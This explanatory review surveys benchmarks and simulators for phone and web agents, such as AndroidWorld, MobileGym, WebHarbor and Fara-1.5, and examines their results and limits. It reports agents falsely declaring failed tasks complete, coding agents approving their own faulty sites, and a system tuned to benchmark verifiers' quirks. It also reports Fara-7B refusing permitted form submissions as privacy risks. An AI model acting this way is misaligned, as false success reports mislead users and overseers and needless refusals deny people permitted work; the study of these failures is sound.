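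Each of the five perfect scores comes from a single run. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time on every task has about a 10% chance of completing all 116 in one run, so a perfect run doesn't mean the agent never fails. One of the five, a later version of AGI-0, used models trained on AndroidWorld tasks, according to its leaderboard note.

Favreau and colleagues describe a sixth system, Minitap, in much more detail. It divides the work among five agents, each of which is a language model with its own instructions. On the task of writing a note and texting its contents to someone, it would work roughly as follows:

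1. The Planner splits the task into subgoals: create the note, type the text, send it to the number.
2. The Contextor captures the screenshot and the list of elements.
3. The Cortex, the main decision-maker, chooses the next actions.
4. The Executor turns these into commands, which run one at a time and stop if one fails.
5. After typing, a program reads the text back from the phone and compares it with the intended text.
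6. The Orchestrator decides whether a subgoal is complete. If one has failed, the Planner makes a new plan.
7. At the end, a verifier compares the phone's state with the original request. A message that the agent typed but didn't send counts as unfinished, and the system goes back to planning.

Another program checks for loops. It issues a warning if, for example, the agent takes the same action on the same screen three times within 12 steps. If it issues a second warning before the agent reaches a new screen, it marks the subgoal as failed.

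Favreau and colleagues tested an early version of Minitap with parts removed, on the 90 tasks that could run on their cloud emulators.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete early system | 79.4% |
| One agent, with most of the checks | 53.3% |
| One agent, without the checks | 41.7% |
| Complete system, with a small model as the Cortex | 10.0% |

Splitting up the work made the largest difference of any design choice. The text comparison, loop detector and final verifier helped as part of a group, but removing any one of them had no clear effect. The design couldn't make up for a weak model in the central role. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the Cortex, a small model could fill all the other roles without a noticeable loss. The extra agents roughly doubled the time per task, from 137 to 281 seconds.

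The early system succeeded 83.2% of the time across all 116 tasks. Favreau and colleagues then improved it over 27 rounds and tested the final version three times on each task, with seeds they hadn't used before.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed in at least one of three attempts | 100% |
| Average success rate | 98.0% |
| Tasks completed in all three attempts | 94.0% |

Seven of the 348 attempts failed, each on a different task. The 98.0% is the more relevant figure for someone who asks the agent to do a task once. In the 100% figure, a task counts as solved even if two of its three attempts fail, and on a real phone a failed attempt might already have sent the wrong message.

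### What the last few points required

Some of the final system's improvements would help on any phone, such as reading a whole list before counting the items and using a calculator tool for sums. Others are closer to learning which interpretation of a request AndroidWorld's verifiers accept.

One calendar task asks for the first event after a certain time, such as 3 p.m., but the verifier expects the event that starts at exactly 3 p.m. The final system has a rule to include anything exactly at the limit unless the request says "strictly". This matches the verifier, but a person who asks what comes after their 3 p.m. meeting would be told about the meeting itself. In another task, the agent copies expenses from a file in which the word "Reimbursable" marks the ones to copy. The verifier rejects any expense whose note includes that word, even though it is part of the note in the file. No version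 of the early system passed this task in 24 attempts. The final system has a rule that such markers aren't part of the content.

The new seeds change the names, dates and amounts, but the 116 templates are the ones Favreau and colleagues used to develop the system. They acknowledge that its improvements may favour this benchmark, so they also ran it on the phone version of the MiniWoB++ pages, which they had not used during development. On the 62 pages that Rawles and colleagues had used, the success rate rose from 70.2% to about 78%, though the rise could be chance. The improvements therefore don't seem to have hurt the system elsewhere, but an agent that almost never fails on AndroidWorld still fails on about a fifth of these much simpler tasks, on which people score 100%. Splitting the work among agents didn't help there either, as the early system scored 78.2% with a single agent and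 the checks but 70.2% with all five agents.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) identifies two further limits of AndroidWorld. The benchmark varies the details of a task but doesn't systematically vary the look of the interface or the data already in an app. It also has no automatic check that every random combination of details makes sense. Favreau and colleagues found combinations that don't, including in two calendar tasks where the agent can be asked for the next event after a time that has already passed.

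Sixteen of Minitap's tasks ran on physical Pixel 7 phones because the cloud emulators had no Bluetooth and couldn't change the date. The final system completed each task at least once, so it can evidently control real hardware. But the tasks and apps were still AndroidWorld's, and none of these tasks also ran on an emulator, so the results don't show whether a physical phone is harder to control than an emulated one.

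### The same tasks with interruptions

A real phone shows notifications and permission requests, and sometimes fails to register a tap. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) adds problems like these to AndroidWorld's tasks while keeping the emulator and the verifiers. Each task gets one problem of one of three types: a changed display, such as larger text or a rotated screen; a delayed or dropped action; or an interruption, such as an advertisement or an update prompt. The table shows the results for six models from the GUI-Owl family, which can operate a phone without a separate planner.

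| Model | Ordinary AndroidWorld | With problems | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 points |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 points |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 points |

Every model scores lower under these conditions than on the ordinary tasks, and the ranking changes somewhat. Twelve of the 15 pairs of models stay in the same order, and Spearman's correlation is 0.77. The model that ranks third on the ordinary tasks ranks first on the harder ones. With 116 tasks, its lead of about 5 points could be chance, but the results don't support choosing the 32-billion-parameter models over the much smaller one if interruptions are common.

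When the display changed, models often tapped where a button would normally have been, and some repeated the useless tap dozens of times. When an advertisement interrupted them, some models worked through it as if it were part of the task. Others closed it correctly but then lost track of the task or reported it finished. Dropped actions did less harm, since the models tended to retry anyway.

Liu, Da and colleagues reduced GUI-Owl-7B's failures by having it check before each action whether it was stuck, whether its last action had worked, whether something was in the way and whether it was still on the right task. Failures fell from 60 to 50 on the tasks with problems and from 44 to 35 on the ordinary ones. Minitap already has similar checks, so its performance might drop less than these models' did. It may still be affected, because it sometimes falls back on screen coordinates, which Favreau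 and colleagues say could fail if the layout changes.

### Everyday apps on physical phones

AndroidReality still uses AndroidWorld's apps, which Wu and colleagues describe in *MobileGym* as mainly system tools and simple open-source programs. *MobileBench-OL*, by a different group (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 agents on physical phones with 80 Chinese apps for everyday uses such as shopping, video, maps and messaging. Many of these apps require an account. The 1,080 tasks come in five sets, and the table gives results for three of the agents.

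| Tasks | M3A | Mobile-Agent-V2 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks in popular apps | 41% | 46% | 61% |
| The same tasks with disruptions | 16% | 37% | 57% |
| Short tasks in less common apps | 26% | 34% | 42% |
| Finding hidden functions | 25% | 42% | 38% |
| Tasks of at least 20 steps | 3% | 3% | 15% |

On short tasks in popular apps, these agents did about as well as on AndroidWorld, or better. M3A had scored 30.6% on AndroidWorld, though possibly with a different language model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 61% on the short tasks, close to the 64.2% that *AndroidReality* lists for it on AndroidWorld, a figure from the model's developers. Short tasks therefore don't seem to be much harder in popular commercial apps than in AndroidWorld's simple ones, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because there were only two agents and the tasks were entirely different.

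Scores fall when the app is less familiar. A task such as finding a product's reviews takes similar steps in two shopping apps, but the buttons look different and are in different places. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 19 points lower on the less common apps than on the popular ones. A high score in 20 fixed apps can't show how well an agent handles unfamiliar ones, especially after its developers have spent months on those same 20.

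Agents do even worse on long tasks, perhaps simply because there are more steps to get wrong. Short tasks in the popular apps take 5.6 steps on average, and long ones take 22.7. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 61% of the short tasks, so if every step is equally likely to go wrong, it should complete 0.61 to the power of 22.7/5.6, or about 13%, of the long ones. It completed 15%. The same calculation gives 3% for M3A, which matches its actual result. This suggests that small improvements in reliability per step would greatly raise success rates on long tasks. To complete 90% of them, an agent would need to get about 99.5% of its steps right, compared with roughly 91.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

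The disruptions were similar to those in *AndroidReality*, and pop-ups again caused trouble. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed about 60% of tasks when its actions were delayed, repeated or ignored, but only 42% when it had to find and hit the right button to close a pop-up.

These agents are much weaker than the ones that now reach 100% on AndroidWorld, so their scores don't show how well the best systems could handle everyday apps. *ProBench* (2025), with over 200 tasks in widely used kinds of app, has the same limitation. The best models it tested completed less than half of the tasks and generally did worse on social and lifestyle apps. MobileWorld, a harder emulator benchmark in which most tasks involve several apps, provides more recent evidence. According to Favreau and colleagues, GUI-Owl-1.5 scores 71.6% on AndroidWorld but only 46.8% on MobileWorld, while the newer Qwen-UI-Agent scores 82.1%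 on MobileWorld. Agents are therefore improving quickly on harder tasks too.

Testing on physical phones brings back the problems that emulators were meant to solve. Researchers can't read the databases of commercial apps, so Wu, Yang and colleagues judge success using rules about what appeared on the screen and what the agent pressed. For example, an agent asked to switch to a random profile picture must have pressed the buttons for changing the picture and for shuffling. These rules agreed with human judges on 97.5% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's attempts, and most of the errors were successes that the rules missed.

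Researchers also can't restore a commercial app to an earlier state. Instead, after each round of tests, an agent carries out 255 tasks that undo what the tested agent did, such as emptying a shopping cart or turning off a display mode. This agent succeeds more than 90% of the time, but its failures leave some phones in the wrong state for the next round. Some actions can't be undone, such as checking in to an app that allows one check-in a day, so the rules also count that task as complete if the screen shows that the user has already checked in.

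This works for an occasional test, but not for large-scale reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues add that the scoring rules can break when an app changes and that the set-up doesn't allow parallel attempts. For these reasons, *MobileGym* imitates everyday apps in a browser.

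## MobileGym: a phone imitated in a browser and checked on real devices

Wu and colleagues built MobileGym, a web page that looks and behaves like an Android phone. They rebuilt WeChat, Alipay, Reddit and other popular apps for it so that researchers could reset the apps and read their data. Because the agent sees only screenshots, they argue that the screens and the responses to its actions must be realistic, but that nothing behind the screen has to match the real app. A small model trained in MobileGym completed 43 of 59 selected tasks on a real phone, compared with 19 before training.

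### Building the apps

MobileGym has 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps, such as Settings, Contacts and Clock. To imitate an app, the developers first explored the real one and noted what each function does and where the back key leads. AI coding agents wrote the imitation from these notes. The developers then compared it with the original and had the agents fix the differences. An everyday app took three to four person-days, and all 28 apps took about 60 person-days. Each imitation has the main functions of the original but leaves out less common ones.

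MobileGym also imitates how Android handles several apps at once. If a user writes half a WeChat message, switches to Alipay to transfer money and then comes back, the draft is still there.

Developers describe each app's navigation as a finite-state machine, which is a list of screens and the actions that lead from one to another. Some actions are conditional. On a profile page, for instance, the same tap can bring up recommendations if the user doesn't follow that person yet, or an unfollow menu if they do. The app runs directly from this description, and a program can search it to find routes to a given screen or ideas for new tasks.

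### State that researchers can read and copy

MobileGym keeps its state as JSON, a text format for structured data, in two layers. The lower layer holds public content that the agent can't change, including more than 190,000 posts, products, places and other items. A much smaller layer on top records what the agent can change, such as the user's messages, orders and settings. The app combines the two layers to draw each screen.

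MobileGym resets the phone just by loading a saved copy of the small layer. Loading the same copy into eight browser pages gives the identical starting points that GRPO requires. Researchers can also edit the copy before a task begins, for example to add a contact or change a bank balance.

Each copy of MobileGym needs less than a tenth of an emulator's memory. It also starts much faster, though Wu and colleagues timed the emulator without the hardware acceleration that usually speeds up its start. For training, the memory savings matter more than the faster start. Wu and colleagues ran 256 copies on one server, using about 100 GB of memory, and finished all 256 test tasks in about six minutes. Another project they cite needed ten servers with a total of 3,840 GB of memory to run 512 emulators.

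This control makes MobileGym less realistic. It has no live recommendations, fraud checks or sudden delays unless somebody writes them into the state. An agent could therefore learn to pay through the imitation Alipay without encountering a security check that would stop it in the real app.

### One task from reset to verdict

One of the hardest tasks asks for the cheapest brand-new Sony Bluetooth headset shipped from Japan, and its price including shipping. An attempt would go roughly like this:

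1. MobileGym restores the starting state and fills in any blanks in the task template.
2. The agent receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a tap, a swipe or opening an app. It searches the imitation eBay, checks each headset's condition and location, and adds shipping to the price.
3. It opens AnswerSheet, an app that exists only in the simulator, and fills in a form. The price field holds a single number, and a hint shows the expected format.
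4. The agent submits the form and declares the task complete. It has 75 steps for all of this, 15 of them to make up for the extra work of the form.
5. A program checks the price against the correct one, allowing a small tolerance, and checks the product name.
6. The program also compares the phone's changeable state before and after the attempt. If the agent has sent somebody a message along the way, for instance, the program reports an unexpected side effect.

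The form avoids the problem of grading free text. A program that searches an answer for the right number could accept "33 or 34", and one that compares wording could reject "34 degrees" when the stored answer is "34°C". A number field prevents both mistakes, but the agent must also follow the format, and it fails if it types "34°C" into the field.

Reported results count each attempt as either a success or a failure. During training, the agent receives a reward equal to the share of checks it passes, minus any penalties. If it passes three of four checks and wrongly declares the task complete, its reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A side effect also reduces the reward by a fifth, and an agent that reaches the goal but keeps going until it runs out of steps loses half.

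### Scores, side effects and false reports

Wu and colleagues tested nine agents on the 256 test tasks, which are separate from 160 training tasks.

| Agent | Success rate | Wrongly declared complete | Attempts with side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0% | 33.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 34.0% | 14.5% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 20.0% | 39.6% | 12.6% |
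| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 7.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 15.1% | 30.4% | 14.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 13.8% | 38.6% | 11.0% |
| Step-GUI-4B | 12.9% | 37.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.4% | 15.9% | 10.0% |

The benchmark is hard even for newer models. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 62.9% for Qwen3.8-Max. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored only 13.8%, although it had completed 61% of short tasks in popular apps on physical phones. The tasks differ, so this gap doesn't show that the imitation apps are harder to operate than real ones. More than a third of MobileGym's test tasks involve at least two apps, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 77.5% on the 20 easiest tasks.

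More successful agents don't always cause fewer side effects. Qwen3.6-Plus has the third-highest success rate but causes side effects most often. GUI-Owl and UI-Venus succeed about equally often, but GUI-Owl makes unintended changes almost twice as often. A check that looks only for the requested result, such as a new calendar event, would miss this difference. The side-effect rate doesn't measure harm, though, because an attempt that changes a setting counts the same as one that sends a message to the wrong person.

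The agents' own reports are also unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 41.2% of its attempts and reported success in about four-fifths of those failures, or 34.0% of all attempts.

Because no real money is at stake, Wu and colleagues could also test seven payment tasks, such as transferring money and linking a bank card. Gemini completed 64.3% of its attempts at these tasks. None of the models explicitly refused in the attempts they inspected. These figures measure ability and don't show whether an agent would ask for confirmation when it should.

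### From the browser to a real phone

For the transfer study, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, the weakest of the nine, with GRPO. In each of ten training steps, the model made eight attempts at each of 12 tasks, or 960 attempts in all. Its success rate on the 256 simulated test tasks rose from 9.4% to 22.2%. Most of the improvement was on tasks of moderate difficulty. Success rose from 12.3% to 37.7% on the second-easiest of four levels, but only from 0.3% to 1.2% on the hardest.

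Running all 256 tasks on a real phone would have been slow and would have required restoring the phone by hand. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks by how often the model succeeded in four simulated attempts before training and four after.

| Group | Successes before | Successes after | Test tasks | Run on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly learned | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 | 26 | 23 |
| Already reliable | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 21 | 18 |
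| Mixed | All other combinations | All other combinations | 20 | 18 |
| Still failing | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 189 | 15, as a check |

No task went from reliable success to failure. Wu and colleagues call the first three groups together the signal subset. They left out eight of its 67 tasks, leaving 59. Four of the eight would have made irreversible changes, three of them to accounts. The other four needed a starting state that the researchers couldn't recreate on the phone, such as an invented history of meetings.

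The phone was a Redmi Note 12 Turbo running the real apps, whose contents and layout differed somewhat from those of the imitations. The model attempted each task once before training and once after. Tasks that asked a question didn't end with AnswerSheet, so the model could reply in ordinary text.

Wu and colleagues had no access to the real apps' data, so they first had Qwen3.6-Plus judge the attempts from screenshots. They then reviewed every verdict by hand and corrected the mistakes. The model misjudged 12 of the 118 attempts, or 10.2%, and in eight of these it accepted a failure as a success. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also misjudged 12 of the attempts, though not all the same ones. Without the manual corrections, the gain on the phone would have been 22 tasks instead of 24. Such errors could do more harm in reinforcement learning, because training would reinforce the actions in failed attempts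 that the judge accepted.

Checking the simulator's state with a program avoids guesswork from screenshots, but the program's criteria for success can still be wrong, as they are in some of AndroidWorld's verifiers. To catch such errors, the developers carried out every MobileGym task themselves.

The corrected results show a large improvement on the phone, according to the breakdown that Wu and colleagues published with their code.

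| Group | Simulator before | Simulator after | Phone before | Phone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly learned | 2.2% | 80.7% | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 73.9% (17 of 23) |
| Already reliable | 95.8% | 95.8% | 61.1% (11 of 18) | 94.4% (17 of 18) |
| Mixed | 12.5% | 52.6% | 22.2% (4 of 18) | 50.0% (9 of 18) |
| All 59 | 33.9% | 76.7% | 32.2% (19 of 59) | 72.9% (43 of 59) |

In one task on the real phone, the model had to publish a post in a Reddit community that requires a label, called a flair, on every post. Wu and colleagues note that the simulator doesn't enforce this rule. Before training, the model kept tapping the greyed-out Post button until it ran out of steps. The trained model tapped it twice, identified the flair as required from its asterisk, chose one and published the post. This is a single attempt, but memorising the simulated app wouldn't have been enough to complete it.

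### What the 95.1% conceals

The model gained 42.8 points in the simulator and 40.7 on the phone, so Wu and colleagues report that it retained 95.1% of the gain. That figure overstates how closely the simulator matched the phone. On the newly learned tasks, the model gained 78.5 points in the simulator and 56.5 on the phone, retaining 72%, and on the mixed tasks it retained 69%. The total is higher because the model also improved by 33 points on the phone in tasks that it could already do reliably in the simulator.

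Those six extra successes are a benefit of the training, but they can't be counted as simulated gain that carried over to real devices, because the group's simulated score didn't change. Without that group, the model retained about 71% of its simulated gain.

Two features of the study probably lowered the ratio. Wu and colleagues counted a task as newly learned only if the model did badly in its four earlier attempts and well in its four later ones. Some of that contrast is luck, which new attempts on the phone wouldn't repeat. The simulated success rates also seem to come from the same attempts used to sort the tasks, so they would overstate the true gain.

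The other is the answer form, which no real phone has. On the 12 newly learned tasks that used it, the untrained model scored 2.1% in the simulator but 25.0% on the phone, so part of the simulated gain may have come from learning to fill in the form.

Differences between groups of tasks also cancel out in the overall success rates. Before training, the model's overall scores were close, at 33.9% in the simulator and 32.2% on the phone. But for tasks it could already do reliably, its score was 35 points lower on the phone, and for tasks it would learn during training, 15 points higher. After training, the two scores were within 7 points of each other in every group.

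The phone results come from only 59 tasks with one attempt each. If the two sets of attempts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 24 to 57 points. Even if the simulated gain were exact, the share of it retained on the phone could be anywhere from 57% to over 100%. The data strongly support an improvement on the phone but can't show how much of the simulated gain transferred.

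The ratio also leaves out most of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues reasoned that the 189 still-failing tasks had no simulated gain to transfer, but this group would also include a task that went from no successes to one in four. Both versions of the model failed every time on the phone on the 15 tasks they sampled. With so few tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as 18%. If the model failed all 189, its success rate on the phone across all but the eight excluded tasks would rise from 8% to 17% after training. A phone owner told only that 95.1% of the gain carried over would probably expect a much more capable agent.

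The study also had no control model trained on something else, so MobileGym may not account for the whole improvement. Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as an "existence proof" that behaviour learned in MobileGym can carry over to a real device, rather than a comprehensive study of transfer, and the results support that description.

### Later training with imitation apps

He and colleagues tested whether practice in MobileGym helps with apps the model has never seen. They used the imitation apps' code to work out which functions could feed into one another, such as reading a meeting's time and putting it in a note. They combined these functions into small programs and ran each one to make sure the task was possible. They then derived the written instruction and the check for success from each program.

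A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, attempted the tasks. He et al. trained Qwen3-VL-8B to copy 1,332 of its successful attempts, and added corrections for situations where the smaller model got stuck. They tested the trained model on MobileGym and three emulator benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| MobileGym | 16.5% | 26.7 points |
| AndroidWorld | 47.4% | 8.6 points |
| AndroidLab | 43.2% | 21.3 points |
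| MobileWorld | 10.3% | 17.6 points |

The emulator results are broader evidence than the 59 phone tasks, since He and colleagues didn't choose the emulator tasks by how much the model had improved in the simulator. The gains vary too much for a single retention ratio to describe them. The model also learned from a stronger model's demonstrations, so demonstrations from a different environment might have helped too. An emulator also lacks the accounts and apps on a user's own phone.

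In *OpenMobile-2*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered the apps in existing simulators too few and too shallow, so they added 35 imitations of commercial apps to MobileGym. These have about 1.5 times as many possible actions per app as MobileGym's original everyday apps and 1.9 times as many links between screens. They then trained a model on tasks from the new apps and from Android emulators. The model's score on SPA-Bench, a benchmark that uses physical phones and includes 58 commercial apps, rose from 31.9 to 59.6. But roughly two-thirds of the demonstrations they collected came from emulators, so we can't tell from this gain how much the imitation apps contributed.

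## Fara-1.5 and WebHarbor: training on copies of real websites

MobileGym's small model trained on imitation apps and then did better on the real ones. Two projects from 2026 also found gains on real websites after training models on copies. *Fara-1.5* (June) presents a family of Microsoft models that operate a browser, and tests how well training on replicas of four websites carries over to the originals. *WebHarbor* (November) presents 153 replicas and a small model trained on 123 of them, which scored higher on live sites than a model trained on live sites. In both projects, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the replicas' resemblance to the originals.

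### How people and coding agents rebuild a site

For *Fara-1.5*, a person first uses the real site while software records the visit. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, turns these recordings into a specification and then into a working copy. The copy has a front end that draws the pages, a back end that carries out the user's requests, and a database. A script fills the database from a short story about an invented user. In the email application, this user works at a small IT firm, so the inbox has project threads with the same few colleagues and calendar invitations that fit the threads. Without this consistency, an agent couldn't complete a task such as moving the meeting that a colleague complained about.

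The first version usually has buttons that do nothing and pages with conflicting information. A person tries the copy and lists the faults, and the coding agent fixes them. After three to five rounds, the copy behaves like the site in the recordings.

*WebHarbor* starts from a list of tasks instead of recordings. The coding agent explores the real site in a browser and builds a first version of the copy, with pictures from the site or similar ones from public sources. It then tries each task on the copy. When it reaches a step the copy doesn't support, it adds the missing page, form or data, resets the site and starts the task again.

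A copy with only the items the tasks mention would be too easy. If a search for a blue kettle under $40 returned a single kettle, an agent could click on it without reading anything. So the coding agent has to add at least five near misses for each task, such as a blue kettle for $45. It also has to remove shortcuts, such as a list of results that reveals an answer meant to be found on a product's own page.

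*Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills its replicas mainly with real data from public sources such as ESPN, Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap. This works for sports results and maps, but nobody publishes a realistic collection of private email or bank accounts, so developers still have to invent that content. *Mage-VL-Cowork* also redirects the original site's address to the copy, so an agent can use the same address as on the live web.

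### One booking, checked in the database

One task on WebHarbor's copy of Airbnb asks the agent to book a New York cultural tour for three guests from Bob's account. The agent has to compare the two cheapest tours and book the cheaper one on its first available date. An attempt would go roughly like this:

1. The system loads a fresh copy of the starting database and stores a second copy where the agent can't reach it.
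2. The agent logs in with the email address and password in the instruction.
3. It opens the two cheapest cultural tours and notes the price, minimum age and activity level of each.
4. It returns to the cheaper one, selects three guests and the first date, and confirms.
5. The replica saves the booking and shows a total and a confirmation code.
6. The agent reports the comparison, the date, the total and the code.
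7. The verifier compares the database with the stored copy and checks the facts in the agent's answer.

The table shows how the database comparison would treat four invented attempts.

| What the agent does | Changes in the database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Books the right tour for three guests | One booking, as requested | Success |
| Leaves the number of guests at one | One booking, for one guest | Failure |
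| Books correctly but also saves another tour to a wishlist | One correct booking and one wishlist entry | Failure |
| Reports a booking without pressing the last button | None | Failure |

A model grading only from the agent's final message might mark the last attempt as successful. The first three attempts would also have cost somebody money on the live site.

WebHarbor's reviewers write a separate checking program for each task. *Fara-1.5* lists the changed rows and uses a language model to check whether they match the request, with no extra changes. For tasks that only involve finding information, *Fara-1.5* compares the agent's reply with an answer prepared in advance.

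Checking the database doesn't help if the site itself is faulty. Microsoft's *Echoverse* describes 12 practice environments, including a site for booking places to stay, where a fault in the guest-count control prevented correct bookings from registering. An agent could do everything right and still fail, and reinforcement learning would have discouraged the right actions. Repairing the control raised the share of affected tasks that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%.

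### What the reviewers found

The WebHarbor team examined 26 replicas in a pilot before settling on its review process. Thirteen had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, 14 had the broken or shallow interactions mentioned earlier, and at least one had both. According to *WebHarbor*, coding agents often overlook such problems while building a site, but people notice them easily.

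A mismatched picture misleads an agent that has to choose a product by its appearance, and a dead button can make a task impossible. A shallow function may harm training the most, because the agent can succeed with habits that fail elsewhere. If a filter has no effect, for example, the agent can learn to ignore filters.

In the final process, contributors guided the coding agents, and reviewers compared each copy with the original and carried out every task from start to finish. Each site went through two or three rounds of review lasting one to two hours each, which adds up to roughly 300 to 900 hours for all 153 sites, not counting the time spent building them. The project took 57 volunteers about five months.

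Xie and colleagues, who built a competing system, found further evidence that coding agents are poor judges of their own work. They examined 229 pairs of reports, one by the agent that built a site and the other by an independent checker. The building agent approved its own work in 219 of the pairs, but the checker found well-supported faults in 39 of the 229.

They also compared their own automatically built copies of five sites with WebHarbor's. In a blind test on 14 page views, human judges found the automatically built copies closer to the original in 12 cases and tied in two. But WebHarbor's copies passed 76.7% of the tests of working functions, compared with 63.3% for the automatically built ones. The result on appearance needs some caution because it favours the group that ran the test, but the result on function goes against that group. A copy can therefore look more like the original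 and still work less well. Human review also seems to have left a fair number of functions missing or broken in WebHarbor's copies, although WebHarbor never set out to copy everything on a site.

### Fara-1.5's test on four live sites

Microsoft's main training data for Fara-1.5 includes task attempts in six simulated applications that normally require a login. To test transfer, the developers used the same method to build four more replicas, this time of sites from the WebVoyager benchmark: Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub (for sharing code) and Hugging Face (for sharing AI models).

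OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted tasks on these replicas. The developers kept only the attempts that were correct, were efficient, and stopped for the user's permission where necessary. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to imitate these attempts, then tested it on the live sites. They compared it with the same model given a small amount of training on other websites.

| Live site | Control | With practice on the replicas | Gain |
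|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 5.0 points |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 12.5 points |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 13.5 points |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 9.8 points |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% | 10.0 points |

The model improved on all four sites, even though the copies' layouts differ from the originals. The percentages are consistent with a single run on 40, 32, 37 and 41 tasks. If so, the model completed 125 of 150 tasks, up from 110, with two more successes on Allrecipes, four on Apple, five on Hugging Face and four on GitHub. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 19 points for the combined gain. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but the differences in gain between sites could easily be due to chance.

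### What the control leaves open

The developers trained the control only enough to operate the browser in the required format, so it had less practice than the other model and none on these four sites. The replicas' fidelity could explain the gain, but other explanations, such as the difference in total practice, are also plausible.

Extra demonstrations from GPT-5.4 might have helped regardless of which websites they took place on. The model could have learned on almost any website to check that a filter had worked, or to stop once it had found the answer. It could also have learned facts about the four sites, such as where Hugging Face lists a model's size, but it might have learned these just as well from saved pages. The practice tasks probably resembled the test tasks too, since there is a limited number of things to do on a recipe site.

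The finished Fara-1.5-9B scored 89.8% on the same four sites. Attempts on websites made up 60% of its training data, and those in simulated applications made up 12.8%. Replicas are therefore not the only way to reach such scores, and may not be the best way when agents can practice safely on live sites.

A better control would have used the same number of demonstrations on unrelated replicas, or on crude copies of the same four sites. Microsoft ran the second kind of test for *Echoverse*, using two of the four sites. It trained one version of a model in a "shallow" copy with short, separate tasks, and another in a "deep" copy, where an early step changes what the agent can do later. It then tested both versions on the live sites.

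| Live site | Before training | Shallow copy | Deep copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

Practice on the shallow copies didn't help, even though Microsoft says the two versions had identical exposure to the sites. This counts against the idea that any extra demonstrations on the right website would help. However, the deep copies also came with longer and more connected tasks, so the benefit may come from the tasks rather than the quality of the copy. The samples are also small, so five points on Allrecipes is only about two tasks, and even the 17-point gain on Hugging Face, which had 37 tasks, could be chance.

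Another result from *Echoverse* suggests that the number of demonstrations matters less than their variety. When Microsoft increased the demonstrations from 6,400 to 20,000 without adding environments, the model's WebVoyager score hardly changed (54.8% to 55.6%), and its Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. But adding more kinds of environment continued to raise the WebVoyager score.

Familiarity with the test sites probably also contributed to Fara-1.5's gain. When Microsoft trained a model on all 12 *Echoverse* environments, most of which have little in common with WebVoyager's sites, its WebVoyager score rose by 5 points, from 66.5% to 71.5%. That is half the gain from training on copies of the test sites, although the two experiments used different training data and covered different parts of WebVoyager.

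### From the open web to applications behind a login

Fara-7B, the previous model in the series, trained only on the open web. Microsoft tested it on new tasks in the six simulated applications that require a login, alongside Fara-1.5-9B, which had trained in them.

| Application | Fara-7B | Fara-1.5-9B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 16.4% | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| Calendar | 11.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
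| Media streaming | 21.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Machine-learning experiments | 11.5% | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| Places to stay | 18.0% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
| Scheduling | 34.3% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Average | 18.8% | 71.8% | 79.4% |

*Fara-1.5* cites Fara-7B's low average as confirmation that skills learned on the open web transfer poorly to applications that require a login. That is probably true, but Fara-1.5-9B differs from Fara-7B in more than its practice environments. It is also larger, starts from a newer base model and learned from a stronger teacher.

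Microsoft had also trained Fara-7B never to take irreversible steps, such as submitting a form. In another test, the user supplied all the information for a form and gave permission to submit it. Fara-7B completed none of these tasks because it refused nearly every form as a privacy risk. A model trained on form filling completed about 80%. Some of Fara-7B's failures in the six applications may therefore come from its trained caution rather than a lack of skill.

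The newer base model probably doesn't explain most of the difference. In *Echoverse*, Microsoft gave Qwen3.5-9B just enough demonstrations to learn the browser actions, and it scored in the single or low double digits in a calendar and a machine-learning application. After training in all the environments, it scored between the forties and sixties in both. Echoverse's simulations differ from Fara-1.5's, but the results suggest that models need to train on this kind of software specifically.

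The 71.8% comes from the same six applications the model trained on, and the developers didn't run these tasks on real mailboxes or calendars. The table therefore shows that practice on the open web was not enough for these tasks, but it doesn't show whether practice on a simulated inbox transfers to a real one.

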